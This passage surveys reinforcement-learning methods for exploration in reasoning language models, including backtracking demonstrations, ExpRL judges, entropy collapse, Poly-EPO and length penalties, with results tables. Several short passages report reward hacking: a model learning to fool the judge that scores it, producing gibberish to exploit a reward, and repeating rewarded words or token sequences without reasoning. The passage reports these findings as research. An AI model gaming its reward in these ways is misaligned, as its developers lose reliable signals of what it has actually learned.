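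The appendix repeats the comparison with budgets from about 1 to 20 billion tokens. Using 20 percent of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations at every budget, and using 80 percent gave the best pass@1 on the hardest problems. For pass@128 on the hardest problems, the 80 percent share was best at 4.2 billion tokens, but reinforcement learning alone was best from 8.4 billion upwards. So mid-training is not always the best use of tokens. Enough reinforcement learning could make up for skipping it, but only because these models already solved some of the training problems, which gave reinforcement learning successes to build on.

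### Why clean solutions may not teach a model to turn back

Fine-tuning on demonstrations takes far less data than mid-training, so the content of each demonstration matters more. Textbook solutions usually go straight to the answer. Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that, in a simple model of search, training on such solutions can fail to teach a language model to backtrack from dead ends.

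Reasoning can be represented as a walk through a graph. The path from the start leads to a fork with W branches, one of which ends at the target. Each branch contains K pairs of nodes in sequence. L parallel edges join the two nodes in each pair, and a single edge connects each pair to the next. The model picks its next edge at random, with probabilities that depend only on the edge it just crossed and the direction in which it crossed it, not on the target or its earlier steps. After pretraining, it is equally likely to take any edge at the current node, including the one it arrived by.

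Shortest paths to the ends of the branches contain only forward moves. Fine-tuning on them makes the model continue forward whenever it is heading forward. It doesn't change the model's probabilities when the model is heading back, because the data contain no backward moves.

Suppose L is 5 and the model has turned back at a dead end. It crosses the nearest pair backwards with probability 5/6. At the far side, one edge leads towards the fork and five lead back into the pair, so it continues towards the fork with probability 1/6. It therefore gets past one pair with probability 5/36, and any wrong move returns it to the dead end. If the branch has three pairs, it returns to the fork on about one attempt in 373. Wei and Kim give the expected search time as proportional to W × L^K, which grows exponentially with the length of the branch.

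Reinforcement learning in the same graph rewards the model for reaching the target and penalizes each step. The model's own rollouts run into dead ends, so training also changes its moves on the way back. The trained model keeps backtracking until it reaches the fork, and its search time is proportional to W × K. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 pairs per branch and five parallel edges, it took about 900 steps on average. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on rollouts from this trained model works just as well, so the weakness comes from the clean data rather than from imitation itself.

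Much of the gap comes from the model's lack of memory. If an outside program stops the fine-tuned model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, its search time falls to W × K × L. A real language model can read its earlier attempts in its own text, so its disadvantage should be smaller. Real models also use the same weights for moving forward and turning back, so training on clean solutions could increase or decrease their backtracking. The proof also lets every rollout run until it finds the target, so reward is never rare. It therefore doesn't cover a model that fails every rollout within its token budget.

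In practice, this means choosing demonstrations that include wrong turns, the backtracking that follows, and the successful continuation. Such examples can come from a model that has already learned, through reinforcement learning, to search.

### How many wrong turns to demonstrate

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that solve puzzles with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last valid step. They fine-tuned models on the programs' solutions and then ran reinforcement learning. The table shows the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in percent. In Arc-1D, the task is to find the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells.

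| Returns per demonstration | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 38.6 | 11.8 |
| One | 92.1 | 59.4 | 20.8 |
| Two (Sudoku: five) | 89.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 |
| Three (Sudoku: ten) | 91.4 | 31.4 | 28.0 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the demonstrations. Three tasks are too few to establish such a rule, and some runs were erratic. On Sudoku, the 3B Qwen model reached 28.9 percent with five backtracks but 0 percent with one or ten. The Countdown results are a stronger reason for caution, because the model did worse with three backtracks than with none.

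Training a model on searches with too many detours may hurt its performance, because the model copies the search procedure along with the habit of searching. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) used a search program that tries one branch after another. They trained some small models from scratch on the program's full search records and others only on its correct solutions. On Countdown, the model trained on searches repeated many of the program's inefficient detours. With equal computation at test time, it solved fewer puzzles than the solutions-only model, which made several independent attempts at each puzzle. On Sudoku, the model trained on searches solved more puzzles than the solutions-only model.

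During GRPO, the model trained on searches found better strategies and improved considerably, while the model trained on correct solutions became more likely to solve a puzzle in one attempt but less likely to solve it when given many. A model that searches poorly can therefore still be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. However, these models had only 17 and 38 million parameters and were trained only on the puzzles.

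Demonstrations can also make a model's rollouts more varied. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solve grade-school problems with up to 64 different heuristics, such as working backwards or solving a simpler case first. They kept one correct solution per heuristic, fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then ran GRPO. With 16 solutions per problem, average pass@64 on six mathematics tests was 48.1 percent, compared with 44.2 percent with GRPO alone.

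Fine-tuning on 16 approaches to each of 463 problems worked about 7 percent better than fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations drawn from 7,408 problems with one solution each. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong final answers left the model worse than it was before. Gandhi and colleagues found no such harm when they primed Llama with wrong Countdown solutions, perhaps because solving Countdown takes little beyond the habit of searching.

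Self-generated data avoids the need for a stronger teacher but requires a lot of sampling. RRV and colleagues drew 128 candidates for every pair of problem and heuristic, which comes to about 15 million answers for 16 heuristics. The method also fails on problems the model can't solve with any heuristic, because there are no correct solutions to train on.

### Rewarding partial progress with ExpRL

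A first stage of reinforcement learning can use such problems if its reward is higher for promising failed attempts than for useless ones. Zhang and colleagues used synthetic problems whose steps a program could check. Rewarding correct steps as well as the final answer raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points. Ordinary mathematics problems don't come with such a program, but many have a written solution.

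*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses these reference solutions to grade rollouts. During training, the model is given only the problem, not the reference solution, and writes its own rollout. A judge, which is a copy of the same starting model, compares the rollout with the reference and scores it from 1 to 5. This score is rescaled linearly to a reward between 0 and 1. If all ten rollouts for a problem end in wrong answers, a check of the final answer gives them the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. The judge, however, may give one rollout 0.5 for finding the right reduction and the others 0.

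This version is called ExpRL-Outcome. A second version, ExpRL-Process, applies the judge after each section of a rollout and rewards the change in score. If the scores after three sections are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the second section gets +0.25 and the third gets +0.5. The first section gets its own score minus the final score, or −0.75, which keeps it from dominating the update. The values for a rollout always add up to zero, so ExpRL-Process mainly moves credit between sections. Oddly, it penalises the opening of a rollout that steadily improves.

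The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to reason at length, so the experiment did not test a raw base model. It was trained on problems it had failed in all 64 attempts. The first stage ran for 230 steps with ten rollouts per problem. Xiang and colleagues compared this stage with fine-tuning on the reference solutions, GRPO with only a final-answer reward (sparse-reward GRPO), and self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the reference solution. Each model then went through 500 steps of sparse-reward GRPO on the same family of problems.

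The table averages the results on four competition-level tests: AIME 2025, AIME 2026, HMMT and IMO-AnswerBench.

| First stage | pass@1 after stage one | pass@16 after stage one | pass@1 after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.5 | 68.4 | – |
| Fine-tuning on references | 4.8 | 30.0 | 24.7 |
| Sparse-reward GRPO | 44.0 | 69.0 | 48.2 |
| Self-distillation | 41.8 | 67.4 | 48.8 |
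| ExpRL-Outcome | 46.4 | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| ExpRL-Process | 46.6 | 70.3 | 51.3 |

Both versions of ExpRL beat sparse-reward GRPO by more than 3 points after the second stage. The largest difference was on HMMT, where ExpRL-Outcome reached 49.1 percent and GRPO 42.9. The gains in pass@16 after the first stage were smaller and less consistent, and on AIME 2025 GRPO scored higher than ExpRL-Process (76.4 percent compared with 74.3). The evidence that ExpRL widens the range of problems a model can solve is therefore weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy in a single attempt.

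The very poor fine-tuning result applies to only one kind of demonstration. People wrote the reference solutions in a style far from the model's own reasoning, and imitating them disrupted a model that already reasoned well. Fine-tuning on longer solutions written by a model, like those in *OctoThinker*, might have worked much better.

ExpRL depends on how accurately its judge scores rollouts. Xiang and colleagues measured how often judges scored correct rollouts too low and incorrect ones too high, then averaged the two error rates. On mathematics, the 4B judge had an error rate of 17.8 percent with the right reference, 39.2 percent without one and 50.4 percent with a reference for a different problem. A 0.6B judge was near 50 percent even with the right reference, about the same as guessing. Judging also takes extra compute, since the first stage produced about 83,000 rollouts and each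 needed at least one call to the judge. The comparison with GRPO gives both methods the same number of steps and does not adjust for this extra compute.

The judge was less useful for programming, where running the code gave a better reward. In a separate experiment with an 8B model trained on mathematics, science and programming, ExpRL-Outcome raised average pass@1 on mathematics from 15.4 to 31.0 percent, compared with 24.9 for GRPO. On programming, GRPO reached 55.0 percent and ExpRL reached 41.9.

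Some evidence suggests that a first stage of reinforcement learning also works on weaker models. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that this stage raised Llama3-8B's average pass@1 about ninefold, to 19 percent. When fine-tuning on reasoning text came first and ordinary RLVR followed, the average reached 38 percent.

### Search habits and knowledge of the problem

After the first stage, Xiang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to label the behaviours in each model's rollouts. ExpRL increased verification, self-correction and backtracking. Sparse-reward GRPO changed them less, and fine-tuning reduced verification. Self-distillation also increased several search behaviours, but its pass@1 after the first stage was slightly lower than the starting model's.

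They explain this by distinguishing the general behaviour a model can cover, such as checking a result or returning to an earlier step, from its knowledge of the particular problem, including the approaches that can solve it. A model may check every calculation in a combinatorics problem and still never think of the right way to split it into cases. Search habits help the model abandon a bad approach, but it also needs access to a good one, meaning a reasonable chance of starting it.

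The comparison with self-distillation shows that more search behaviour is not enough. It doesn't establish that missing knowledge was the reason, because self-distillation also trained the model to match a teacher whose predictions were very different from its own. Still, it is useful to choose the training according to whether a model lacks search behaviour or knowledge. Demonstrations of backtracking suit a model that can already use the necessary solution methods but gives up or answers too early. A model that lacks those methods needs training on text that contains them, or a reward that gives credit for coming close to one.

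### Checks before moving on

The first thing to check is whether the success rate on hard problems rose. This can be measured by sampling 64 new rollouts from both the original and the changed model on each problem that the original model failed in all of its first 64 rollouts. The original model needs new rollouts because it may solve some of these problems on a second try without any further training. If the changed model were compared only with the first round, those successes would look like an effect of the new stage.

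The next step is to compare the success rates with the marker words and behaviour labels. If "wait" and "let me check" have become common but the model solves no more hard problems, it has probably learned a style. If it solves more of them without using such words, there is no reason to add them. If both have risen, comparing rollouts for the same problem will show whether those that backtrack succeed more often, which matters because GRPO will reinforce that difference.

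Chain length and average counts of behaviours such as backtracking can be misleading measures of exploration. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), fine-tuning lengthened the average chain from 7,148 to 8,361 tokens, while the frequency of backtracking fell from 24.2 to 14.4. Reinforcement learning left both averages almost unchanged but shifted backtracking towards problems the model could solve. If chains have become longer, it is also necessary to check what share of rollouts hit the token limit.

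A fall in pass@1 alone is not necessarily a reason to stop. When RRV and colleagues fine-tuned on one solution per problem, average pass@1 fell from 11.1 to 9.3 percent while pass@64 rose slightly, from 46.3 to 46.9 percent. A large fall in both, like the one after fine-tuning on references in *ExpRL*, means the new stage has damaged the model.

The last check is a short GRPO run from both the original and the changed model, with the same problems and token budget. This run can show differences that earlier scores miss. In *OctoThinker*, checkpoints mid-trained on 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar scores at first, and the advantage of the second appeared only after reinforcement learning. The original model should also get enough extra training steps to match the computation used by the new stage, because if it catches up, the new stage was unnecessary.

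## How training narrows exploration and what slows the narrowing

Reinforcement learning tends to favor the solutions a model already finds often and make its rare ones rarer, because an approach the model rarely tries rarely earns a reward. A model can therefore become more accurate while it stops producing solutions it used to find. It may no longer start those solutions, or it may have lost the ability to finish them. If it can still finish them, it only needs some way to start, but if it has lost the ability, it would need new training.

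In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) measured access and execution separately on Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They found that most of the narrowing happens in the first few tokens of the calculation.

### Counting the solutions that disappear

Zhou and Li treated two solutions as the same if they differed only in the order of additions or multiplications. They then grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 share the opening "4 ×". Other solutions open with "5 −", "7 ×" or "9 −". A typical problem had two or three openings that could lead to a solution.

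They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and saved it every 25 steps. They then sampled 320 rollouts from each saved version for each of 150 new problems. They also tested a public series of models that someone else trained with GRPO from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
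| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.268 |

Coverage rose early in training and then fell. The base model wrote fewer than 3 percent of its answers in a valid format, so much of the rise probably came from learning the format. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285 and coverage fell by two thirds. Accuracy did not improve over the last 125 steps, but coverage kept falling, so stopping at step 150 would have been better for both.

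Some of this fall may come from the test's length limit, which cut answers off at 256 tokens, while training had allowed 1,024. The model solved 58 problems at both step 50 and step 275, and another 33 only at step 50. Those 33 account for slightly more than half of the fall in coverage. At step 275 the model gave no readable answer to any of them in 320 attempts per problem, and it still solved none when Zhou and Li allowed 2,048 attempts. But it may still have been searching when it ran out of tokens. When Zhou and Li cut failed attempts at these problems at a point where the model was about to try again, and let it continue without a hint, 11.7 percent of the continuations were correct.

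The other 58 problems are better evidence of narrowing. Coverage on them fell from 0.564 to 0.286 even though the model solved them much more often than before. The GRPO series also had a limit of 1,024 tokens in testing, and its coverage still fell by 43 percent.

### Openings the model can finish but no longer starts

To find where in a solution the probability had dropped, Zhou and Li wrote out 1,530 valid solutions and calculated how likely the PPO model was to produce each token at training steps 25 and 275. For tokens before the first operation, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token, which makes each token about 90 times less likely. For tokens after it, the log-probability fell by 0.28 nats per token, a factor of 1.3. In the GRPO series, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token.

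The ratios of 16 and 11 make the contrast look somewhat larger than it is, because the opening is only about two tokens long. In the PPO run, the opening lost 8.5 nats in total and the rest of the solution lost 3.1. The largest drop also came at a token to which the model already gave a probability of only about 0.02 percent at step 25, so part of the shift may reflect unfamiliar wording in the written-out solutions rather than the choice of number.

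Next, Zhou and Li supplied the opening, with text such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model write the rest. At step 275, the model reached a valid solution with the intended opening in 21.2 percent of attempts, compared with 1.8 percent when it had to choose the opening itself. Some increase is automatic, because the 1.8 percent also depends on how often the model chose that opening. But the model also did much better than chance, since only 7.0 percent of possible continuations from these openings reach the target. Its execution had improved during training too, as it succeeded in 11.3 percent of attempts when given the same openings at step 50.

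Even some openings that the model had stopped choosing were still usable. At step 275, it never chose 28 openings that it had used at step 50. When Zhou and Li supplied them, it finished 52.9 percent of attempts correctly, about the same as the 47.5 percent at step 50. It succeeded only 8.7 percent of the time on a wider set of 276 openings that it never sampled, many of which it had probably never used much. An approach that was once common is therefore much easier to bring back than one the model hardly ever tried.

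Supplying an opening does not always help, though. In the late GRPO model, it raised the share of solutions with the intended opening from 10.4 to 18.8 percent but lowered the share of attempts that reached any valid solution from 43.4 to 35.4 percent. The model succeeded more often with openings it generated itself, so some of the narrowing was toward openings that worked better.

### The first calculation in mathematics problems

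Nobody can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li took six mathematics tests and measured how much the first calculation varied across 64 rollouts.

| 7B model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| Qwen2.5 after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.526 | 0.795 | 1.240 |
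| OLMo-3 after fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 |
| OLMo-3 after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 |

The second row shows the model that Zeng and colleagues trained directly from the base model. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given the number left today. The base model worked backwards from today's number in 10 of its 59 correct rollouts. After RLVR, the model did so in none of 64 rollouts, and in 53 of them it set up the same equation instead.

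The trained model could still use most of the first steps it had abandoned. When Zhou and Li gave it first calculations that only the base model had used, it reached a correct answer in 85.0 percent of attempts on GSM8K and 71.3 percent on MATH-500. Execution matters more in these problems than in Countdown because hundreds of tokens can follow the first calculation. In a separate test on Countdown, the later model's advantage in finishing a solution shrank as the remaining calculation got longer.

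### Entropy collapse

Token entropy usually falls during training too. When it gets close to zero, the model gives almost all the probability to one token at nearly every position, and its rollouts for a problem become near copies. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The copies tend to succeed or fail together, so GRPO has fewer informative groups to learn from. If the share of informative groups falls on problems the model has not yet mastered, entropy may be collapsing.

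Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw this sharp early fall in all their runs that took no steps to prevent it. They fitted a simple formula to the relation between entropy H and test performance R:

R = −a e^H + b,

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. As H approaches zero, R approaches its ceiling, b − a. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, the experiments covered 11 models from four families. Over the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain. The formula gives almost exactly this result for a starting entropy of 0.3 nats, whatever the values of a and b. After fitting the constants to the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues could predict performance over the next 200 with a typical error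 of about 1 percent.

They conclude that the model improves by using up entropy, so performance stops improving when the entropy runs out. The formula helps predict when an ordinary run will level off, but it doesn't show that falling entropy causes the gains. Entropy and performance both change quickly at first and slowly later, and many pairs of quantities with that pattern would fit a smooth curve. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also describes runs with random rewards and no clipping in which entropy rose while test performance improved.

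The reason entropy usually falls is better established. To a first approximation, an update that changes the raw scores of the possible next tokens by Δz changes the entropy by

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where π is the probability of each token and the covariance is taken over those tokens, weighted by π. In an idealised policy-gradient update, each score changes by η π A, where η is the learning rate and A is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives the form derived in *CE-GPPO* (2025):

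ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, π A).

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50. If the likely token has an advantage of +0.5 and the unlikely one −2, the covariance is 0.18, and with η = 0.1 the entropy falls to 0.48. Reversing the signs raises it to 0.52. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards likely tokens or penalises unlikely ones, and rises when it does the reverse. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. This makes sense for a fairly good model, since the tokens it favours are more often the right ones.

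*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and reduces it by changing those tokens' weight in the update. It also finds that models whose entropy collapses more are worse calibrated, meaning their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

### Limiting the updates that reduce entropy most

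A small share of tokens contributes most of the covariance, so Cui and colleagues restricted the updates on those tokens in two ways. Clip-Cov leaves some of the tokens with the highest covariance out of the update, while KL-Cov keeps them but penalises the model for changing their probabilities.

DAPO introduces a simpler method called "clip-higher". Within one update, training stops rewarding increases in a token's probability past a set limit, and clip-higher raises that limit, for example from 20 to 28 percent. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then be pushed up to 0.0128 instead of 0.012 before the reward stops. This mostly helps unlikely tokens, since likely ones seldom reach the limit.

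verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the two covariance methods in an open-source training library, gives these results for Qwen2.5 models. The averages cover seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

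When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. The larger model benefited much more than the smaller one. But keeping entropy up can lower scores on some benchmarks. With clip-higher, the 32B model gained 14 points on the AIME but lost 7 on MATH-500.

Raising the sampling temperature is a simple way to slow the narrowing, but *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that it only postpones entropy collapse. According to the same paper, giving high-entropy tokens extra weight often fails to control entropy, because it also magnifies the changes in entropy at those tokens.

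### When training does not simply narrow exploration

The OLMo-3 model in the table above became much more accurate after RLVR, while the variety of its first calculations hardly changed. Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from another model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, its pass@1 rose from 0.633 to 0.732, while the entropy of its first calculation fell slightly, from 1.168 to 1.130. On GSM8K, that entropy rose slightly.

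Both models had been trained on long reasoning before RLVR, which may have helped to preserve their variety. But OLMo-3 also differs from the Qwen models in its pretraining, data and training recipe, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In a further experiment, Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on up to four different solutions to each Countdown problem. Its coverage reached 0.709, compared with 0.268 for the late GRPO model, but its pass@1 was lower, at 0.333 compared with 0.429. They then ran GRPO on the fine-tuned model for 500 steps. Its token entropy averaged only 0.085 nats over the last 100 steps, which they take as a sign that the narrowing had returned. However, the fine-tuning solutions were written from 12 templates, which probably made the wording very predictable before GRPO began, and they don't report coverage after GRPO.

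Training with reinforcement learning can also carry over to unfamiliar problems better than training by imitation. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* compares the two, again with a starting model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Both methods improved accuracy on every set of problems, but the gains from imitation were concentrated on synthetic problems like those in training, while reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from human-written sources. The accuracy results don't show whether the model's solutions became more or less varied.

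Training can increase exploration in agents that act and see the results, as it did for the smallest model in the slot machine experiments by Schmied and colleagues. A player who finds a better machine early can use it for the remaining pulls, so trying more machines can increase the total reward within a single episode. In mathematics with a final-answer reward, a rollout that uses an unusual method gets no more reward than one that uses the usual method, and often gets less.

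### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng and colleagues change the advantage so that tokens the model was unsure about count for more. If A is a token's usual advantage and H its entropy, the new advantage is

A′ = A + min(αH, |A|/κ).

They set κ to 2 and α to 0.4 for GRPO. The second term in the brackets limits the bonus to half the size of the original advantage, so a token in a wrong answer can never get a positive advantage.

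In the earlier group of eight Countdown rollouts, two were correct, and each of those has an advantage of 1.73. At a token with an entropy of 0.69, an even choice between two options, the bonus is 0.28, which raises the advantage to 2.01. At a near-certain token, the bonus is almost zero. In a wrong rollout, the same bonus raises the advantage at an uncertain token from −0.58 to −0.30. Training with the bonus therefore reinforces uncertain choices more when they lead to success and penalizes them less when they don't.

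The table compares this with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. Pass@k uses k = 256 on the AIME, 128 on AMC 2023 and 16 on MATH-500.

| Test | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, entropy term | pass@k, GRPO | pass@k, entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 46.7 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| MATH-500 | 55.3 | 58.5 | 65.4 | 74.0 |

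The entropy term did not lower pass@1 here. The gain in pass@256 on the 2024 AIME was only three problems out of 30. When Cheng and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead, pass@256 on that test fell from 83.3 to 80.0, a difference of one problem.

The entropy term doesn't keep entropy high. At step 2,000, entropy was 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it, because larger rewards for uncertain choices soon make the model more certain about them. The bonus shrinks as this happens, which limits its effect. The model with less entropy also solved more problems, which is further evidence against using entropy to measure exploration. Both runs used clip-higher. When Cheng and colleagues removed it from ordinary GRPO, entropy fell to 0.03.

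An older alternative adds an entropy bonus to the training objective, which directly rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, entropy jumped after step 1,500, a sign of unstable training. The resulting model scored higher than the one trained with their own method in pass@1 on the 2024 AIME (16.0 compared with 12.6) but lower on the other three tests. If entropy rises suddenly and accuracy doesn't improve, that is a reason to reduce or remove the bonus.

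The entropy term makes rollouts longer, which takes more compute. In one example from Cheng and colleagues, the answer grew from 725 tokens to 3,023 as the model worked through more cases and reached the correct result. Extra length can also be padding, so they checked how often the model repeated itself and found no increase. They cite earlier work that used a less robust reward, which counted reasoning words, and the model learned to repeat those words without doing the reasoning.

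They have no results for Llama models. Under ordinary GRPO and PPO, Llama stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates. An entropy bonus has little effect on exploration if the model no longer produces a chain of thought.

### Rewarding a set of answers

GRPO compares rollouts with each other but rewards each one separately, so a rollout gets no extra reward for differing from the others. An alternative is to give a set of rollouts a shared reward. In pass@k training, this reward is 1 if at least one rollout in the set is correct and 0 otherwise.

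*Poly-EPO* derives the resulting advantage for a single rollout. With sets of n rollouts and a success rate of p, a correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − p)^n, the chance that the whole set would otherwise have failed, and a wrong one has an advantage of −p(1 − p)^(n−1). The table compares these values, for sets of four, with the ordinary advantage before division by the standard deviation.

| Success rate | Ordinary, correct | Ordinary, wrong | pass@4, correct | pass@4, wrong |
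|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.90 | −0.10 | +0.656 | −0.073 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.063 | −0.063 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.0001 | −0.0009 |

Pass@k training therefore concentrates on hard problems and almost stops once the model solves a problem regularly. This should slow the narrowing, because the updates barely reinforce the most common approach on problems that are nearly solved, but pass@1 also improves more slowly. When the model still fails half the time, the gap between a correct and a wrong rollout is already down to an eighth of its usual size. The checker's mistakes on very hard problems also carry relatively more weight. If pass@k improves while pass@1 stalls, a smaller set or a final stage of ordinary GRPO may help.

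Pass@k training still doesn't reward a different approach as such, since every correct rollout for a problem gets the same advantage. *Poly-EPO* adds such a reward by scoring a set of n rollouts as

f = (average reward) × (number of different approaches / n).

A judge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sorts the rollouts by approach. In the main experiment, the model generates eight rollouts per problem, which can form 70 sets of four. A rollout's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

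Suppose seven of eight rollouts for the finite-sum problem use induction, and four of those seven are correct. The eighth uses telescoping and fails. The rollouts then have the following advantages.

| Rollout | Ordinary advantage | *Poly-EPO* advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, by induction | +0.50 | +0.018 |
| Wrong, by induction | −0.50 | −0.036 |
| Wrong, by telescoping | −0.50 | +0.036 |

The failed attempt at telescoping gets twice the advantage of a correct proof by induction, because including it in a set doubles the number of approaches. This helps if the model failed at telescoping for lack of practice. If telescoping can't solve the problem, training makes a useless approach more common and lowers pass@1. The bonus shrinks as the approach becomes more common, which limits the damage.

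Another option is to add a bonus for variety to each rollout's ordinary reward, but this is harder to balance. Suppose the bonus is λd, where d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unusual the rollout is. If the success rate is p, a wrong rollout has a positive advantage only if its d exceeds the average d by more than p/λ. With λ = 0.5, this is impossible once the success rate is above 0.5, so as the model improves, the bonus stops reinforcing unusual attempts that fail.

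The *Poly-EPO* experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 math problems. Under GRPO, the number of different approaches among correct rollouts began to fall after about 200 steps, while under *Poly-EPO* it kept rising. Pass@k on new problems improved by up to 20 percent. On two artificial tasks with unlimited valid strategies, a smaller model trained with *Poly-EPO* found more than five times as many successful strategies as one trained with GRPO.

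The count of approaches on mathematics problems is the weakest part of this evidence because the same judge rewarded and measured variety. Lee and colleagues found that a model can learn to fool the judge it is trained against. The gains in pass@k don't depend on the judge, and neither does the paper's finding that *Poly-EPO* rollouts diverge from each other at an earlier token than GRPO rollouts.

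The judge adds computation to training. With 128 problems per step and 850 steps, it has to sort about 109,000 groups, each with up to 33,000 tokens of reasoning. The paper warns that a judge may be unable to process longer answers all at once. During training, the model sometimes produced gibberish or guesses without reasoning, which don't count as approaches in the score. A growing number of such answers is an early sign that the model is starting to exploit the reward.

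### Rewarding longer search within one chain

A model can also try more ideas within a single rollout. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models rarely do this because they are unlikely to generate long chains of reasoning. If the chance of stopping after each token is at least ε, the probability of reaching length L is at most (1 − ε)^(L−1). With ε = 0.001, fewer than 2 percent of answers would reach 4,000 tokens. Models that have learned to reason at length can have a much lower chance of stopping mid-argument, so this concern applies mainly to models that write short answers.

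Their remedy penalises wrong answers that are too short. For each problem, the target length is the length of the initial model's answer plus a fixed number of extra tokens. The added reward is

R_len = −η (L_target − L)

if the answer is wrong and shorter than the target, and zero otherwise. Here η sets the size of the penalty. A second penalty applies when short sequences of tokens recur too often in the chain, which discourages the model from filling the extra space with repetition.

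Suppose the initial answer had 2,000 tokens and the target is 3,000. A wrong answer of 2,200 tokens loses 800η, while a wrong answer of 3,100 tokens loses nothing. A correct answer of any length also loses nothing, so the penalty doesn't push the model to lengthen answers that already work. GRPO normally provides no learning signal when all the rollouts in a group fail, but with this penalty the longer failures get a higher reward than the shorter ones. This keeps the model learning on hard problems, but it also teaches the model to write more even if the extra text brings it no closer to a solution.

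Wang and colleagues report average gains over GRPO and a variant called GSPO of 4.4 percent on mathematics-style reasoning tests like those in training and 2.7 percent on other kinds of test. They used Qwen3 and Llama models. The gains are in accuracy, so there is no sign of a loss in pass@1. But if answers become 50 percent longer, each rollout takes at least 50 percent more tokens, so a fair comparison would give GRPO the same total number of tokens.

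They measure exploration by counting the different short token sequences in a chain. This count correlated with length at more than 0.96 in their GRPO and GSPO runs, which is almost inevitable because a longer text has room for more different sequences. When they rewarded the count directly, the model learned to raise it without reasoning better. Even in the ordinary runs, the share of sequences that were new fell as answers got longer.

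When a length reward fails, answers get longer while accuracy stays flat, and more rollouts hit the token limit. Reading a few of the longest wrong answers will show whether the model is trying new ideas or rechecking the same one. Even a successful length reward doesn't guarantee more variety across rollouts, because the model could work through the same list of ideas in each one.

### Restoring variety with early weights

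If training has already narrowed a model's exploration, an earlier version of the model can help. Zhou and Li tested several ways to recover solutions from their PPO model at step 275. They chose the settings on 50 problems and measured the results on another 100, with 64 rollouts per problem.

| Change | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 0.282 | 0.125 |
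| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Average layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
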